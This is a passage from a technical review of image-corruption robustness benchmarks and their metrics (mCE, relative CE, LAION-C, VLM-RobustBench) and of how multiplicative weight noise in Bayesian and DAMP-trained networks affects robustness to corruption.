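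Each corruption type has one file. According to *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), the first 10,000 images in each file have severity 1 and the last 10,000 have severity 5. Code that reads only as many images as the clean test set contains will therefore test only the mildest severity, and the only sign of the error will be an unusually good score.

The extra types are also easy to include by accident. The file list in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.cifar* mixes them alphabetically with the 15 test types, so a loop over the whole list averages over 19. An average may cover 15 types, 19, or 18 if a study leaves one out, and these averages are not directly comparable. On the ImageNet versions, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, has a mean error of 78.9% over 15 types and 78.1% over 19, a difference that can matter when two methods are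 close.

*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) departs further from the original. Mu and Gilmer started with 31 candidate corruptions of handwritten digits and kept 15 that caused varied failures with little redundancy. Seven of the 15 are modified ImageNet-C types. The others include shifts, rotations, zigzag lines across the digit and an edge detector that leaves only outlines. Each type has a single severity, which they tuned until networks made mistakes but people could still read the digits.

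A small convolutional network trained on clean digits has a published mean accuracy of 91.2% on MNIST-C, compared with 99.2% on clean digits. That mean includes the clean test set as a sixteenth condition; over the 15 corruptions alone, it is 90.7%. Three adversarially trained networks made more than twice as many errors as this network.

Mu and Gilmer also measured the effect of training on the test corruptions. Fine-tuning on all 31 candidates raised mean accuracy to 98.0%. When they left out one type at a time and tested on that type, accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%, so most of the apparent robustness came from having trained on the same corruptions.

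### Corruption error and mCE

Let $E^{f}_{s,c}$ be the share of images that network f misclassifies under corruption type c at severity s. The corruption error (CE) for that type is

$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average CE over the 15 corruption types, and lower is better. Papers usually multiply it by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

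The relative corruption error compares how much each network declines from its own clean error:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^{f}_{s,c} - E^{f}_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}$$

The relative mCE is the average of the relative CE over the corruption types. The table gives the published values for ResNet-50, a common 50-layer baseline. The errors in the last column are calculated by multiplying ResNet-50's CE by AlexNet's error.

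| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 relative CE | ResNet-50 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 104 | 71 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 107 | 73 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 107 | 77 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 97 | 62 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 126 | 74 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 107 | 61 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 110 | 64 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 101 | 68 |
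| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 97 | 62 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 79 | 54 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 62 | 32 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 89 | 61 |
| Elastic | 64.6 | 85 | 146 | 55 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 111 | 55 |
| JPEG | 60.7 | 77 | 132 | 47 |

The 15 CE values sum to 1,153, an average of 76.9. The published mCE is 76.7, and the difference comes from rounding each CE to a whole number. The relative CEs average 105.0, as published.

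A network can do better than AlexNet on CE but worse on relative CE, as ResNet-50 does on JPEG compression. ResNet-50 misclassifies 47% of compressed images and AlexNet 61%, so ResNet-50's CE is below 100. But compression raises ResNet-50's error by about 23 percentage points, from 23.9% on clean images, and AlexNet's by only 17, from 43.5%, so ResNet-50's relative CE is 132. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from such figures that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet on corrupted images came mostly from better general accuracy.

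A classifier with poor accuracy can still have a low relative mCE if corruption reduces that accuracy only slightly. For example, a classifier that gives the same answer to every image has a relative mCE of zero, because corruption does not change its answers.

### How the choice of average affects the result

Dividing by AlexNet's errors is meant to put easy and difficult corruptions on a common scale. It also gives the same improvement more weight on corruptions where AlexNet's error is lower. Reducing error by one percentage point lowers the CE by 1.8 for brightness, where AlexNet's error is 56.5%, but by only 1.1 for impulse noise, where it is 92.3%. The same reduction lowers the relative CE by 7.7 and 2.0, respectively.

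Suppose method A lowers ResNet-50's error on impulse noise by 10 points, method B lowers its error on brightness by 8 points, and neither changes anything else.

| Score | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in mean accuracy (percentage points) | **0.67** | 0.53 |
| Reduction in mCE | 0.72 | **0.94** |
| Change in median error over types | 0 | 0 |

Method A has the better mean accuracy, and method B has the better mCE. The median stays at about 62% with either method, because brightness was already among the easier corruption types and impulse noise is still among the harder ones. Using the median prevents one type with very poor results from dominating the score, but it can also mean that the score doesn't reflect those results at all.

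All of these scores also combine the severities. Suppose one network has errors of 30, 35, 45, 60 and 80% on fog at severities 1 to 5, and another has 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60%. Their total errors are equal, so their CEs are too, even though the first network is better in light fog and the second is better in heavy fog. Only a curve of error against severity shows this difference.

The scores discussed so far use only the predicted class and don't measure confidence, so for a Bayesian network one also wants NLL and ECE on the corrupted images. Averaging NLL over test conditions of equal size gives the same value as pooling all the images, but for ECE the two values can differ. If a network is 75% confident on every image, but 85% accurate in bright images and 65% accurate in fog, its ECE is 0.10 in each condition and zero on the pooled images. Computing ECE separately for each corruption type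 and severity avoids this cancellation.

The image files can affect the result even when the corruption formulas are identical. The last column of the ResNet-50 table averages 61%, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, report 58.1% for a ResNet-50 with corruptions computed in memory. They warn that results can change when the corrupted images aren't saved as compressed files first, especially for corruptions that alter fine detail. They also trained their own network, so the files may explain only part of the gap.

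### Overlapping corruption types

ImageNet-C gives each type equal weight, although three of them are kinds of noise and four are kinds of blur. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured how far robustness to one type carries over to another. They define robustness as accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. Write g(a→b) for the gain in robustness to type b from adding type a to the training images. The overlapping score of a and b is

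$$O_{a,b} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{g(a\to b)}{g(b\to b)} + \frac{g(b\to a)}{g(a\to a)}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction is the benefit of training on the other corruption divided by the benefit of training on the tested one. If blurred training images raise robustness to noise by 0.1 and noisy ones raise it by 0.4, the fraction for noise is 0.25. A score of 1 means the two types are interchangeable as training data, and a score of 0 means training on one does not, on average, improve robustness to the other.

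Laugros and colleagues computed the scores on 100 ImageNet classes with two architectures and got similar patterns. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped considerably. They then split the benchmark into the eight types that overlap most (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) and the other seven, and compared the mean CE of several published ResNet-50 models.

| Training method | Eight overlapping types | Other seven types |
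|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 |
| AugMix (mixes of simple image transformations) | 66 | **65** |
| ANT (noise learned to be difficult) | **60** | 68 |

ANT has the lower mCE of the two robust methods, about 64 against 66, because the overlapping group makes up eight fifteenths of the score. AugMix would have the lower mCE if that group made up less than a third, so the ranking depends on how heavily the score weights noise and blur.

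Overlap between corruptions is acceptable in some applications. A camera on a moving vehicle may produce blurred images far more often than frosted ones, and Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness weights corruptions by how often they occur. Equal weights stand in for frequencies that nobody has measured. Reporting the four groups separately lets readers apply their own weights.

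Laugros and colleagues also found that a plain border around the image and a plain square over part of it did not overlap with any of the benchmark's 15 corruption types. ANT's CE was 58 on the border and 71 on the square, worse than the standard network's 53 and 63. A good mCE is therefore weak evidence of robustness to missing parts of an image.

### Training images that resemble the test

Data augmentation adds randomly altered versions of the training images. The rule against training on the test corruptions excludes exact matches, but an augmentation can still have much the same effect as a test corruption. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, Mintun and colleagues found that geometric augmentations greatly improved accuracy under motion blur, although no training image had motion blur. The training images were made by overlaying several altered copies of each original, and slightly shifted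 copies look blurred when overlaid. Augmentations that only changed colours did not help.

To measure this resemblance, they represented each transformation t by f(t), the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a network trained with ordinary augmentation. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a \in A}\ \big\|\, f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\,\big\|$$

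where A is a large random sample of augmentations and the expectation runs over random versions of the corruption. They use the nearest augmentation and not the average one because rare examples can be enough. In a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the trained network's error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had it. Across 512 augmentation schemes, this distance had a rank correlation with test error above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 types.

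Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and selected the 10 least similar to ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that the new set, ImageNet-C-bar, would be about as difficult as ImageNet-C for a network trained with default augmentation.

| ResNet-50 training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain over default, old set | Gain over default, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
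| Default augmentation | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix score equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its improvement, while AugMix keeps more than half. Augmentation can therefore give some general robustness, particularly if it is varied. The new set is unlikely to be simply harder, because five robust networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent rise in error.

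This criticism also applies to the four tuning types, which Mintun and colleagues consider too similar to the 15 test types to reveal whether a method generalises. For example, tuning on speckle noise tends to select settings that also suit Gaussian noise. A second test set with dissimilar corruptions is a better check. A comparison of input and output factors should at least use the same augmentation for all networks, because differences in augmentation could have a larger effect than the factors.

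### Web-scale training data and LAION-C

Models trained on billions of images from the web have probably seen blur, noise and compression already. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION, a large web collection. They designed six artificial distortions that such collections are unlikely to contain:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar colour.
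- **Glitched** shifts horizontal sections and colour channels.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image as short line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with overlapping figures.
- **Stickers** covers it with small patches of other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate cells of a grid.

Each distortion has five intensities. The set uses 273 images from each of 16 broad classes, such as "bird" and "boat", and contains about 131,000 distorted images in total. FID, a standard measure of distance between image collections, is about 70 between LAION-C and LAION, and about 40 between ImageNet-C and LAION. This supports the claim that the new distortions are less familiar, although FID doesn't measure how much any one model has benefited from exposure.

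Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two more seconds to choose a class. Random guessing would give 6.25% accuracy.

| Classifier | Mean accuracy on LAION-C (%) |
|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best model tested | **67.5** |
| Best human observer | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 |
| Average human observer | 47.0 |
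| ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet | 19.9 |

The models' advantage came mainly from the stickers, shapes and checkerboard. On mosaics, the best person scored 58.0%, higher than every model. A better score on LAION-C does not necessarily mean better object recognition, since stickers at the highest intensity cover about 92% of the object and some models seem to rely on the background that is still visible. The distorted images do retain usable information, as one large model improved from 57% to 88% after fine-tuning on the six distortions.

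Whether ImageNet-C is a good test depends on the model's training data. Its corruptions are still largely new to a rank-1 Bayesian network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. They are a doubtful test of a model that was pretrained on web images and then given uncertain factors, because the pretraining data may already include similar corruptions. LAION-C suits that case better, but a score on its mosaics and stickers is weak evidence of robustness to fog.

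### Corruption tests for models that read images and text

Models that answer questions about images complicate testing because they can sometimes guess the answer from the text alone. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 types of alteration to the images in two multiple-choice tests, MMBench and MMMU-Pro. Forty-two types have three severities each, and the other seven are simple operations such as flipping the image, which makes 133 conditions. The study evaluated 11 openly available models and based its main comparison on nine of them.

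On MMBench, mild glass blur lowered these nine models' scores by 8.1 percentage points on average, while a severe change in brightness lowered them by 1.6. ImageNet-C divides a model's errors by a reference network's because corruption types differ in difficulty. More surprisingly, mild glass blur lowered scores more than severe glass blur did. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) contains a similar case, in which a model's accuracy on visual questions rose from 56.8% to 60.5% as overexposure increased from the lowest to the highest of three severities. Severity levels chosen by eye may not match the order of difficulty for these models, so each level needs its own score.

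Saxena and colleagues use mCE with a different reference model for each test, so their values cannot be compared with those for ImageNet-C. They also divide the loss of accuracy under corruption by the accuracy that the model gains from having the image at all. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B ranks first on this relative measure, at −6.8%, but its mCE of 98.9 is close to the reference model's 100. The image adds only 7.1 points to its accuracy, so there is little benefit for corruption to remove. The negative score means that accuracy rose under corruption by about half a point, or fewer than three of the 532 questions.

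*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adapts the ImageNet-C corruptions so that they don't vary randomly between runs. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) scores models by the percentage drop from severity 1 to severity 5, which leaves out the clean score. A model that scores 90% on clean images, 50% at severity 1 and 45% at severity 5 has a drop of 10%, while one that scores 90%, 85% and 68% has a drop of 20%, although it is more accurate at both severities.

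## How noise on hidden units can protect against corruption, and how much to use

Corrupting a photograph changes the values that a network's hidden units compute, and so does randomly drawing the factors. Trinh and colleagues base their explanation of robustness on this similarity. During training, the network learns to predict the right label while the random factors disturb its hidden units. If a corruption later changes the units' values no more than these disturbances did, the network has already learned to predict the right label despite changes of that size.

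### From a corrupted image to shifted activations

Write a corrupted image as x + g₀(x), where g₀ is the change to the pixels. The resulting change in the output of layer ℓ is, to first order,

$$g_\ell(x) \approx J_\ell(x)\, W_\ell\, g_{\ell-1}(x)$$

J_ℓ is a diagonal matrix of the activation function's slopes at each unit. With ReLU, the slope is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, so each layer multiplies the shift by its weights and sets the result to zero at inactive units. The approximation ignores units that the corruption switches on or off, so it is less accurate for severe corruptions.

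In the cat-and-dog classifier, haze changes the pixels by (−0.4, 0.4). This changes the scores by (−1.2, 0.8), from 1.7 and 1.2 to 0.5 and 2.0.

Trinh and colleagues measure a network's sensitivity to a corruption by the mean square shift, the average squared length of the change in its final output:

$$\mathrm{MSS}_g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert g_L(x_n)\rVert^2$$

For the hazy cat alone, the squared shift is 1.44 + 0.64 = 2.08. This measure is only a rough guide to errors, because adding 2 to both scores would give a squared shift of 8 and leave the softmax probabilities unchanged.

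Training on corrupted images reduces the shift directly, but only for corruptions the designer thought to include, whereas random factors don't require choosing corruptions in advance. Suppose the two scores were hidden units with further layers after them, and each had an output factor with mean 1. Factors of 0.29 and 1.67 would turn the clean values into the hazy ones. If the factors have a standard deviation of 0.32, this pair lies just inside the region that contains 99% of draws, so the later layers will sometimes receive similar values labeled "cat" during training. At a standard deviation of 0.16, both factors are more than four standard deviations from the mean, and training will practically never produce them.

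Separate evidence links shifts inside the network to lost accuracy under corruption. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ranked the first-stage channels of a trained ResNet-18 by how far corruption moved them. They kept either the more stable or the less stable half, set the other half to zero and retrained a linear classifier on clean images. The network with the more stable channels lost less accuracy under corruption. The share of stable features also fell with depth, so a noise spread that covers the shifts near the input may be too narrow in deeper layers.

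### Implicit corruptions

If a draw of the factors acts like a corruption, it should be possible to find the corrupted image it stands for. Trinh and colleagues call the change to that image an implicit corruption. They record the network's output f_Z(x) for a clean image x under one draw Z. Then they use gradient descent to look for an image x′ that produces the same output from the averaged network f̂, which is the mean over draws:

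$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f_Z(x) - \hat f(x')\rVert^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert x' - x\rVert^2$$

The search changes the pixels and keeps the weights fixed, much like a search for adversarial examples. A smaller λ lets the image differ more from the original, so the corruption is more severe.

The toy classifier is small enough to solve exactly with λ = 0. Output factors of 0.9 and 1.2 turn the clean scores into 1.53 and 1.44. With both factors at 1, changing the image from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.86, 0.19) gives the same scores, so this draw corresponds to a faint haze. In a real network, the match is only approximate, and the matching image may not look like any familiar corruption.

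### A low-entropy and a high-entropy network

A wider posterior should cover more corruptions. Its width can be measured by its entropy, which for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is ln σ plus a constant, so doubling every σ adds about 0.69 nats per factor.

Trinh and colleagues trained two versions of ALL-CNN-C, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, with 25 runs of each. Both versions had only output factors and a single normal component. The standard deviations started at about 0.16 in one version and 0.32 in the other. Entropy fell during training but remained higher in the version that started with larger standard deviations.

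The test used 95 corruption functions: 19 types at five severities each. For one test image, the researchers compared the final-layer outputs under these corruptions with the outputs for the clean image under random draws. Most mild corruptions fell inside the 99% region of both networks, but only the high-entropy network's region also contained a large share of the severe ones. Over the whole test set, this network had a lower NLL on clean images and at every corruption severity.

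The comparison of regions is less conclusive than it looks because it uses a projection onto two dimensions, and a point inside the region in those two dimensions can lie outside it in others. The clean score is also better, so it is unclear how much of the advantage under corruption comes from coverage and how much from a better network overall.

In a second experiment, each network generated eight implicit corruptions for each of 1,024 test images, and both networks classified all the corrupted images. Each network lost little accuracy on its own corruptions. This was almost guaranteed, because the search reproduces an output that the network gave under its own noise, and training had already pushed such outputs towards the right label.

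Testing each network on the other's corruptions is more informative. Both networks did worse on these than on their own, but the high-entropy network handled the low-entropy network's corruptions better than vice versa, which fits the mechanism. However, draws from a wider posterior probably require larger changes to the image, so the two sets may not have been equally difficult. Trinh and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and in their conference talk they limit the result on self-generated corruptions to "this small experiment".

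### Rewarding entropy during training

A wide start is a crude way to get a wide posterior, because variational inference narrows the factors again to fit the training data. Trinh and colleagues therefore reward entropy by subtracting γ times the entropy H[q] from the usual training loss for uncertain factors:

$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma = \mathcal{L} - \gamma\, H[q]$$

The KL terms in the loss already include an entropy bonus with weight 1, so the total weight on entropy is γ + 1. For a factor that the data do not constrain, the best standard deviation is √(γ + 1) times the prior standard deviation. With a prior standard deviation of 0.3 and γ = 3, that is 0.6. For constrained factors, the standard deviation is also about √(γ + 1) times its value at γ = 0, if the weights stay fixed and the log-likelihood is close to quadratic. Factors that the data constrain strongly therefore still have smaller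 standard deviations than the rest.

Minimising this loss is equivalent to approximating a flattened posterior, proportional to

$$\big(p(D \mid W, r, s)\,p(W, r, s)\big)^{\tau}, \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{\gamma+1}$$

When γ = 1, the exponent is one half, so odds of 9 to 1 between two settings become 3 to 1. A posterior flattened this way is called "hot". Trinh and colleagues call τ the temperature, so their hot posteriors have temperatures below 1. The more common convention uses the reciprocal, γ + 1, so a temperature copied from one codebase to another may need to be inverted.

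For a VGG16 network on CIFAR-100, with five runs per setting, performance rose with γ up to a point and then fell, on both clean and corrupted images. The best γ was higher for severities 4 and 5 than for severities 1 to 3, and other architectures and datasets showed similar patterns. A γ tuned on clean validation images will therefore tend to be too low for heavy corruption. It can instead be tuned on the four extra corruption types, but the result then depends on the severities chosen.

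Published spreads differ widely. Dusenberry and colleagues use normal priors with a standard deviation of 0.1 on CIFAR and 0.05 on ImageNet. For their larger networks, Trinh and colleagues set both the prior and the starting spread to about 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the architecture, before adding any entropy reward. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of score. In a large sweep, Dusenberry and colleagues found that a larger starting spread lowered accuracy, improved calibration and left NLL about the same. Since training changes the spread, the fitted standard deviations are more useful to report than the starting ones.

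### Why more noise costs clean accuracy

Trinh and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy on clean images to limited capacity. A network that must classify images under more varied disturbances has less capacity left for the fine distinctions that help on clean ones.

If independent output factors with a standard deviation of 0.16 multiply the toy classifier's clean scores of 1.7 and 1.2, "dog" gets the higher score in 7% of draws. With a standard deviation of 0.32, it does so in 23%. Making all the weights ten times larger would not help, because the noise would grow by the same factor as the gap between the scores. Training has to increase the gap relative to the size of the scores, which is difficult for classes that differ only in a faint detail.

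An experiment with wrong labels supports the capacity explanation. Trinh and colleagues mislabelled some of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a ResNet18 on the full set. As γ increased, the training NLL rose much faster on the mislabelled images than on the others, even when most labels were wrong. Memorising a wrong label takes more capacity than learning a general pattern, and the noise made memorising harder, which improved performance on clean test images. How much noise can be added before clean accuracy falls therefore depends partly on the quality of the labels.

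### The number of components

A mixture can also cover a wider range of values by having more components. Dusenberry and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 components on CIFAR-10, with five runs for each number and training length tuned separately. Accuracy, NLL and ECE improved from 1 to 8 components on both clean and corrupted images, then worsened at 16.

They suspect that the batch size caused the decline. Their code copies every image once per component and keeps the number of rows in a batch constant to save memory. With 512 rows, for example, a batch contains 128 different images if there are four components, but only 32 if there are 16. They suggest sampling components instead of running all of them on every image. Until someone tests this, the decline is weak evidence that large mixtures are harmful in themselves.

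The improvement up to 8 has a possible confound too. Dusenberry and colleagues normally use one draw per component at test time, so a larger mixture also averages more predictions. Extra draws help on their own, as their results for a single trained model with four components show:

| Draws per component | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Corrupted NLL | Corrupted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
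| 1 | 96.3 | 76.7 | 0.84 | 0.080 |
| 4 | 96.3 | 77.3 | 0.80 | 0.074 |
| 25 | 96.3 | **77.8** | **0.77** | **0.070** |

A comparison of different K should therefore hold the total number of draws fixed.

Trinh and colleagues compared mixtures of 1, 2 and 4 components while also varying γ. The best performance on clean images was about the same for all three. On corrupted images, mixtures with more components consistently did better, and their best γ was higher. Comparing mixtures at a single γ can therefore put the larger ones at a disadvantage.

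They suggest that a mixture follows the true posterior more closely as it widens. Almost all of the entropy reward comes from widening the components rather than separating them. Separating K components adds at most ln K to the entropy, whereas widening 1,000 factors by 1% adds about 10.

### Noise against blur

If the coverage explanation is right, independent noise should protect better against corruptions like pixel noise than against those like blur. Pixel noise disturbs many units more or less separately, as independent factors do, whereas blur simultaneously weakens all the units that respond to fine detail.

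Suppose a corruption shifts each of 100 units by one standard deviation in a fixed pattern, for a total distance of ten standard deviations. A random draw of noise moves the units about as far overall, but typically only about one standard deviation in the direction of that pattern, so noise of the right total size can still produce almost none of the corruption's shift.

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested this with a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They added Gaussian noise to the activations of the second convolutional layer, froze the weights up to that layer and retrained the rest on clean images. They compared three kinds of noise with the same average variance: equal variance on every unit, a separate variance for each unit, and the full covariance of the shifts that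 the test corruption causes. The table gives mean accuracy over ten runs at corruption strength 4.

| Corruption | No noise | Equal variances | Separate variances | Full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 | **0.82** |
| Impulse noise | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.72 | **0.82** |
| Snow | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.56 | **0.79** |
| Contrast | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.18 | **0.49** |
| Motion blur | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 | **0.64** |

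Independent noise helped against the two kinds of pixel noise but did nothing for motion blur. Noise with the blur's pattern more than doubled accuracy on blurred images. This result is good evidence that the direction of the noise matters, but the method isn't a general defence, because measuring the pattern requires examples of the corruption. A pattern measured from one corruption was mostly useless against others, except between related corruptions such as Gaussian and impulse noise.

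Adding more noise sometimes lowered accuracy, even when the noise had the right pattern. At blur severity 3, quadrupling the variance lowered accuracy from 0.70 to 0.64. Stronger noise also reduced accuracy on clean images.

Rank-1 factors may do better against blur than the independent noise in this experiment, because in a convolutional layer a low sampled factor weakens an edge-detecting channel across the whole image, as blur does. But the factors still vary independently between channels, while blur affects many channels together.

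### Training noise without a posterior

If the protection comes from training under noise, a network should keep some of it without any posterior. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, tested such a network. They start from an identity for a unit with weights w whose input x shifts by ε:

$$w^\top(x+\epsilon) = (w \circ \xi)^\top x, \qquad \xi = 1 + \epsilon / x$$

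The vector ξ does not depend on w, so it is the same for every unit in the layer and acts as an input factor. For the hazy cat it is (0.56, 5). The second factor is large because the second pixel was dark, and no factor would work if that pixel were exactly zero. Factors close to 1 therefore imitate changes in existing activity better than the appearance of new activity.

The paper also proves that the loss on corrupted training images is at most the loss on clean images under some multiplicative perturbation of the weights, plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The proof covers simple feedforward networks without normalisation or attention and assumes the loss is locally convex. It shows that a suitable perturbation exists, but not that randomly drawn perturbations will resemble it. For that step, the researchers assume that robustness to easily simulated disturbances carries over to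 real corruptions.

DAMP multiplies every weight by its own random number during training and uses the weights without this noise at test time. It splits each batch into parts and draws different random numbers for each, so training takes about as long as usual. The 2022 node-based networks used four draws per training image and took about four times as long to train as a single-pass method.

The table shows errors for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, averaged over three runs. SAM trains the network under the small additive change to the weights that raises the loss most. ASAM does much the same with a multiplicative change. Training with either method takes twice as long as training with DAMP.

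| Method | Clean error (%) | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-C-bar error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 23.6 | 61.7 | 61.6 |
| DAMP | 23.8 | **58.6** | **58.7** |
| SAM | 23.2 | 60.2 | 60.7 |
| ASAM | **22.8** | 58.9 | 59.2 |

DAMP improves on dropout by 3.1 points on ImageNet-C and by 2.9 on ImageNet-C-bar, a set of corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, on which Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its advantage. The protection therefore doesn't seem to depend on resemblance to the usual test corruptions. On CIFAR-100, DAMP also beat ordinary training on every corruption type, including the blurs. This counts against a strict version of the coverage explanation, in which independent noise protects only against noise-like corruptions.

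Adding random numbers to the weights, instead of multiplying the weights by them, helped only slightly. Dusenberry and colleagues point out that multiplying a weight by a normally distributed factor is the same as adding noise in proportion to the weight. This proportionality may explain the difference, because a network can reduce the relative effect of fixed-size additive noise by enlarging its weights, but multiplicative noise grows with the weights.

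### Coverage or flatness

ASAM's result does not fit the coverage explanation well. ASAM trains on one worst-case perturbation at a time rather than a broad random spread, yet its error on corrupted images is close to DAMP's. Both methods may work by making the loss flatter, meaning less sensitive to small changes.

Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, derive such an effect for noise on the input image. Gaussian noise with variance σ² adds roughly σ²/2 times the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the pixels, which is a penalty on curvature. The same expansion for independent factors on hidden activations a_i gives

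$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] \approx \text{loss} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i a_i^2\, \frac{\partial^2\, \text{loss}}{\partial a_i^2}$$

The penalty is heaviest on strongly active units. On this view, training makes the network less sensitive to changes around each image, so a corruption can be harmless even if no noise sampled in training resembled it.

For small shifts, the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Noise with the blur's covariance penalises curvature in the blur's direction, so the results of Preble and colleagues fit both. For large shifts, the expansion is no longer accurate and the predictions differ. If the coverage explanation is right, shifts that leave the region the noise sampled should cause more errors than shifts of the same length that stay inside it. A test would check, image by image, whether lying inside the region predicts a correct answer in networks with equal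 clean accuracy. If it did not, the coverage explanation would lose most of its support. Trinh and colleagues plotted the region for a single image and reported average scores for whole networks, which does not establish this link.

A network may learn to tolerate noise on its hidden units without becoming more robust to image corruption. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), a small network trained on MNIST with multiplicative noise developed nearly binary activations. These activations withstand the noise very well because multiplication leaves zeros unchanged and large values usually remain easy to tell from zero. However, they offer no obvious protection when blur changes which units are active.

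Wiemann and colleagues also found that adding noise to the training images only in occasional epochs, with clean epochs in between, improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. They suggest that the noisy epochs help training escape poor solutions while the clean epochs preserve what the network has learned. Their noise was on the pixels, so it remains to be tested whether switching the factors' noise on and off would also reduce the accuracy lost on clean images.

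## Choosing between input factors, output factors and both

A layer can have uncertainty on its input factor s, on its output factor r, or on both. Dusenberry et al. and Trinh et al. each trained all three versions and tested them on clean and corrupted images. Both found that the choice hardly matters on clean images, but their results differ on corrupted ones.

### The two direct comparisons

| | Dusenberry and colleagues | Trinh and colleagues |
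|---|---|---|
| Network | Wide ResNet 28-10 | VGG16 |
| Images | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100-C |
| Mixture components | 4 | 4 |
| Runs per setting | 3 | 5 |
| Control of the noise | Tuned prior standard deviation | Prior standard deviation of 0.3, entropy reward γ tuned for each setting |
| Clean images | Similar accuracy, slight differences in NLL and ECE | Similar |
| Corrupted images | Both factors best on accuracy, NLL and ECE | Both about equal to output only, input only slightly worse |

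Both papers show these results only in plots, so readers have to estimate the size of each difference by eye. With three or five runs per setting, a "slightly worse" result is weak evidence on its own.

Trinh and colleagues report the same patterns for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and PreActResNet18 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They conclude that output factors are sufficient if they have enough components, and they use only output factors in their main benchmark.

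In their one-sided networks, Dusenberry and colleagues kept the other factor as a trained point estimate, whereas Trinh and colleagues left it out. Trinh and colleagues' list of settings has a misprint in which the output-only setting is given the letter used elsewhere for input factors.

Dusenberry and colleagues hypothesize that adjusting the uncertainty of both the inputs and the outputs of each layer makes a network more robust to a shift in the data, but they did not test this separately. Their theorem on rank-1 noise gives the hypothesis little support, since the proof needs noise only on the input factor.

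### What each factor does within one layer

The following derivation is not from either paper, but it shows how the two kinds of noise differ. Take one output unit and write a_j = W_ij x_j for the contribution of input j, so that without noise the unit computes the sum of the a_j. Let all factors be independent, with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The variance of the unit's value before the activation function is then

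$$\text{input factors:}\quad \mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_j s_j a_j\Big) = \sigma^2 \sum_j a_j^2$$

$$\text{output factor:}\quad \mathrm{Var}\Big(r_i \sum_j a_j\Big) = \sigma^2 \Big(\sum_j a_j\Big)^2$$

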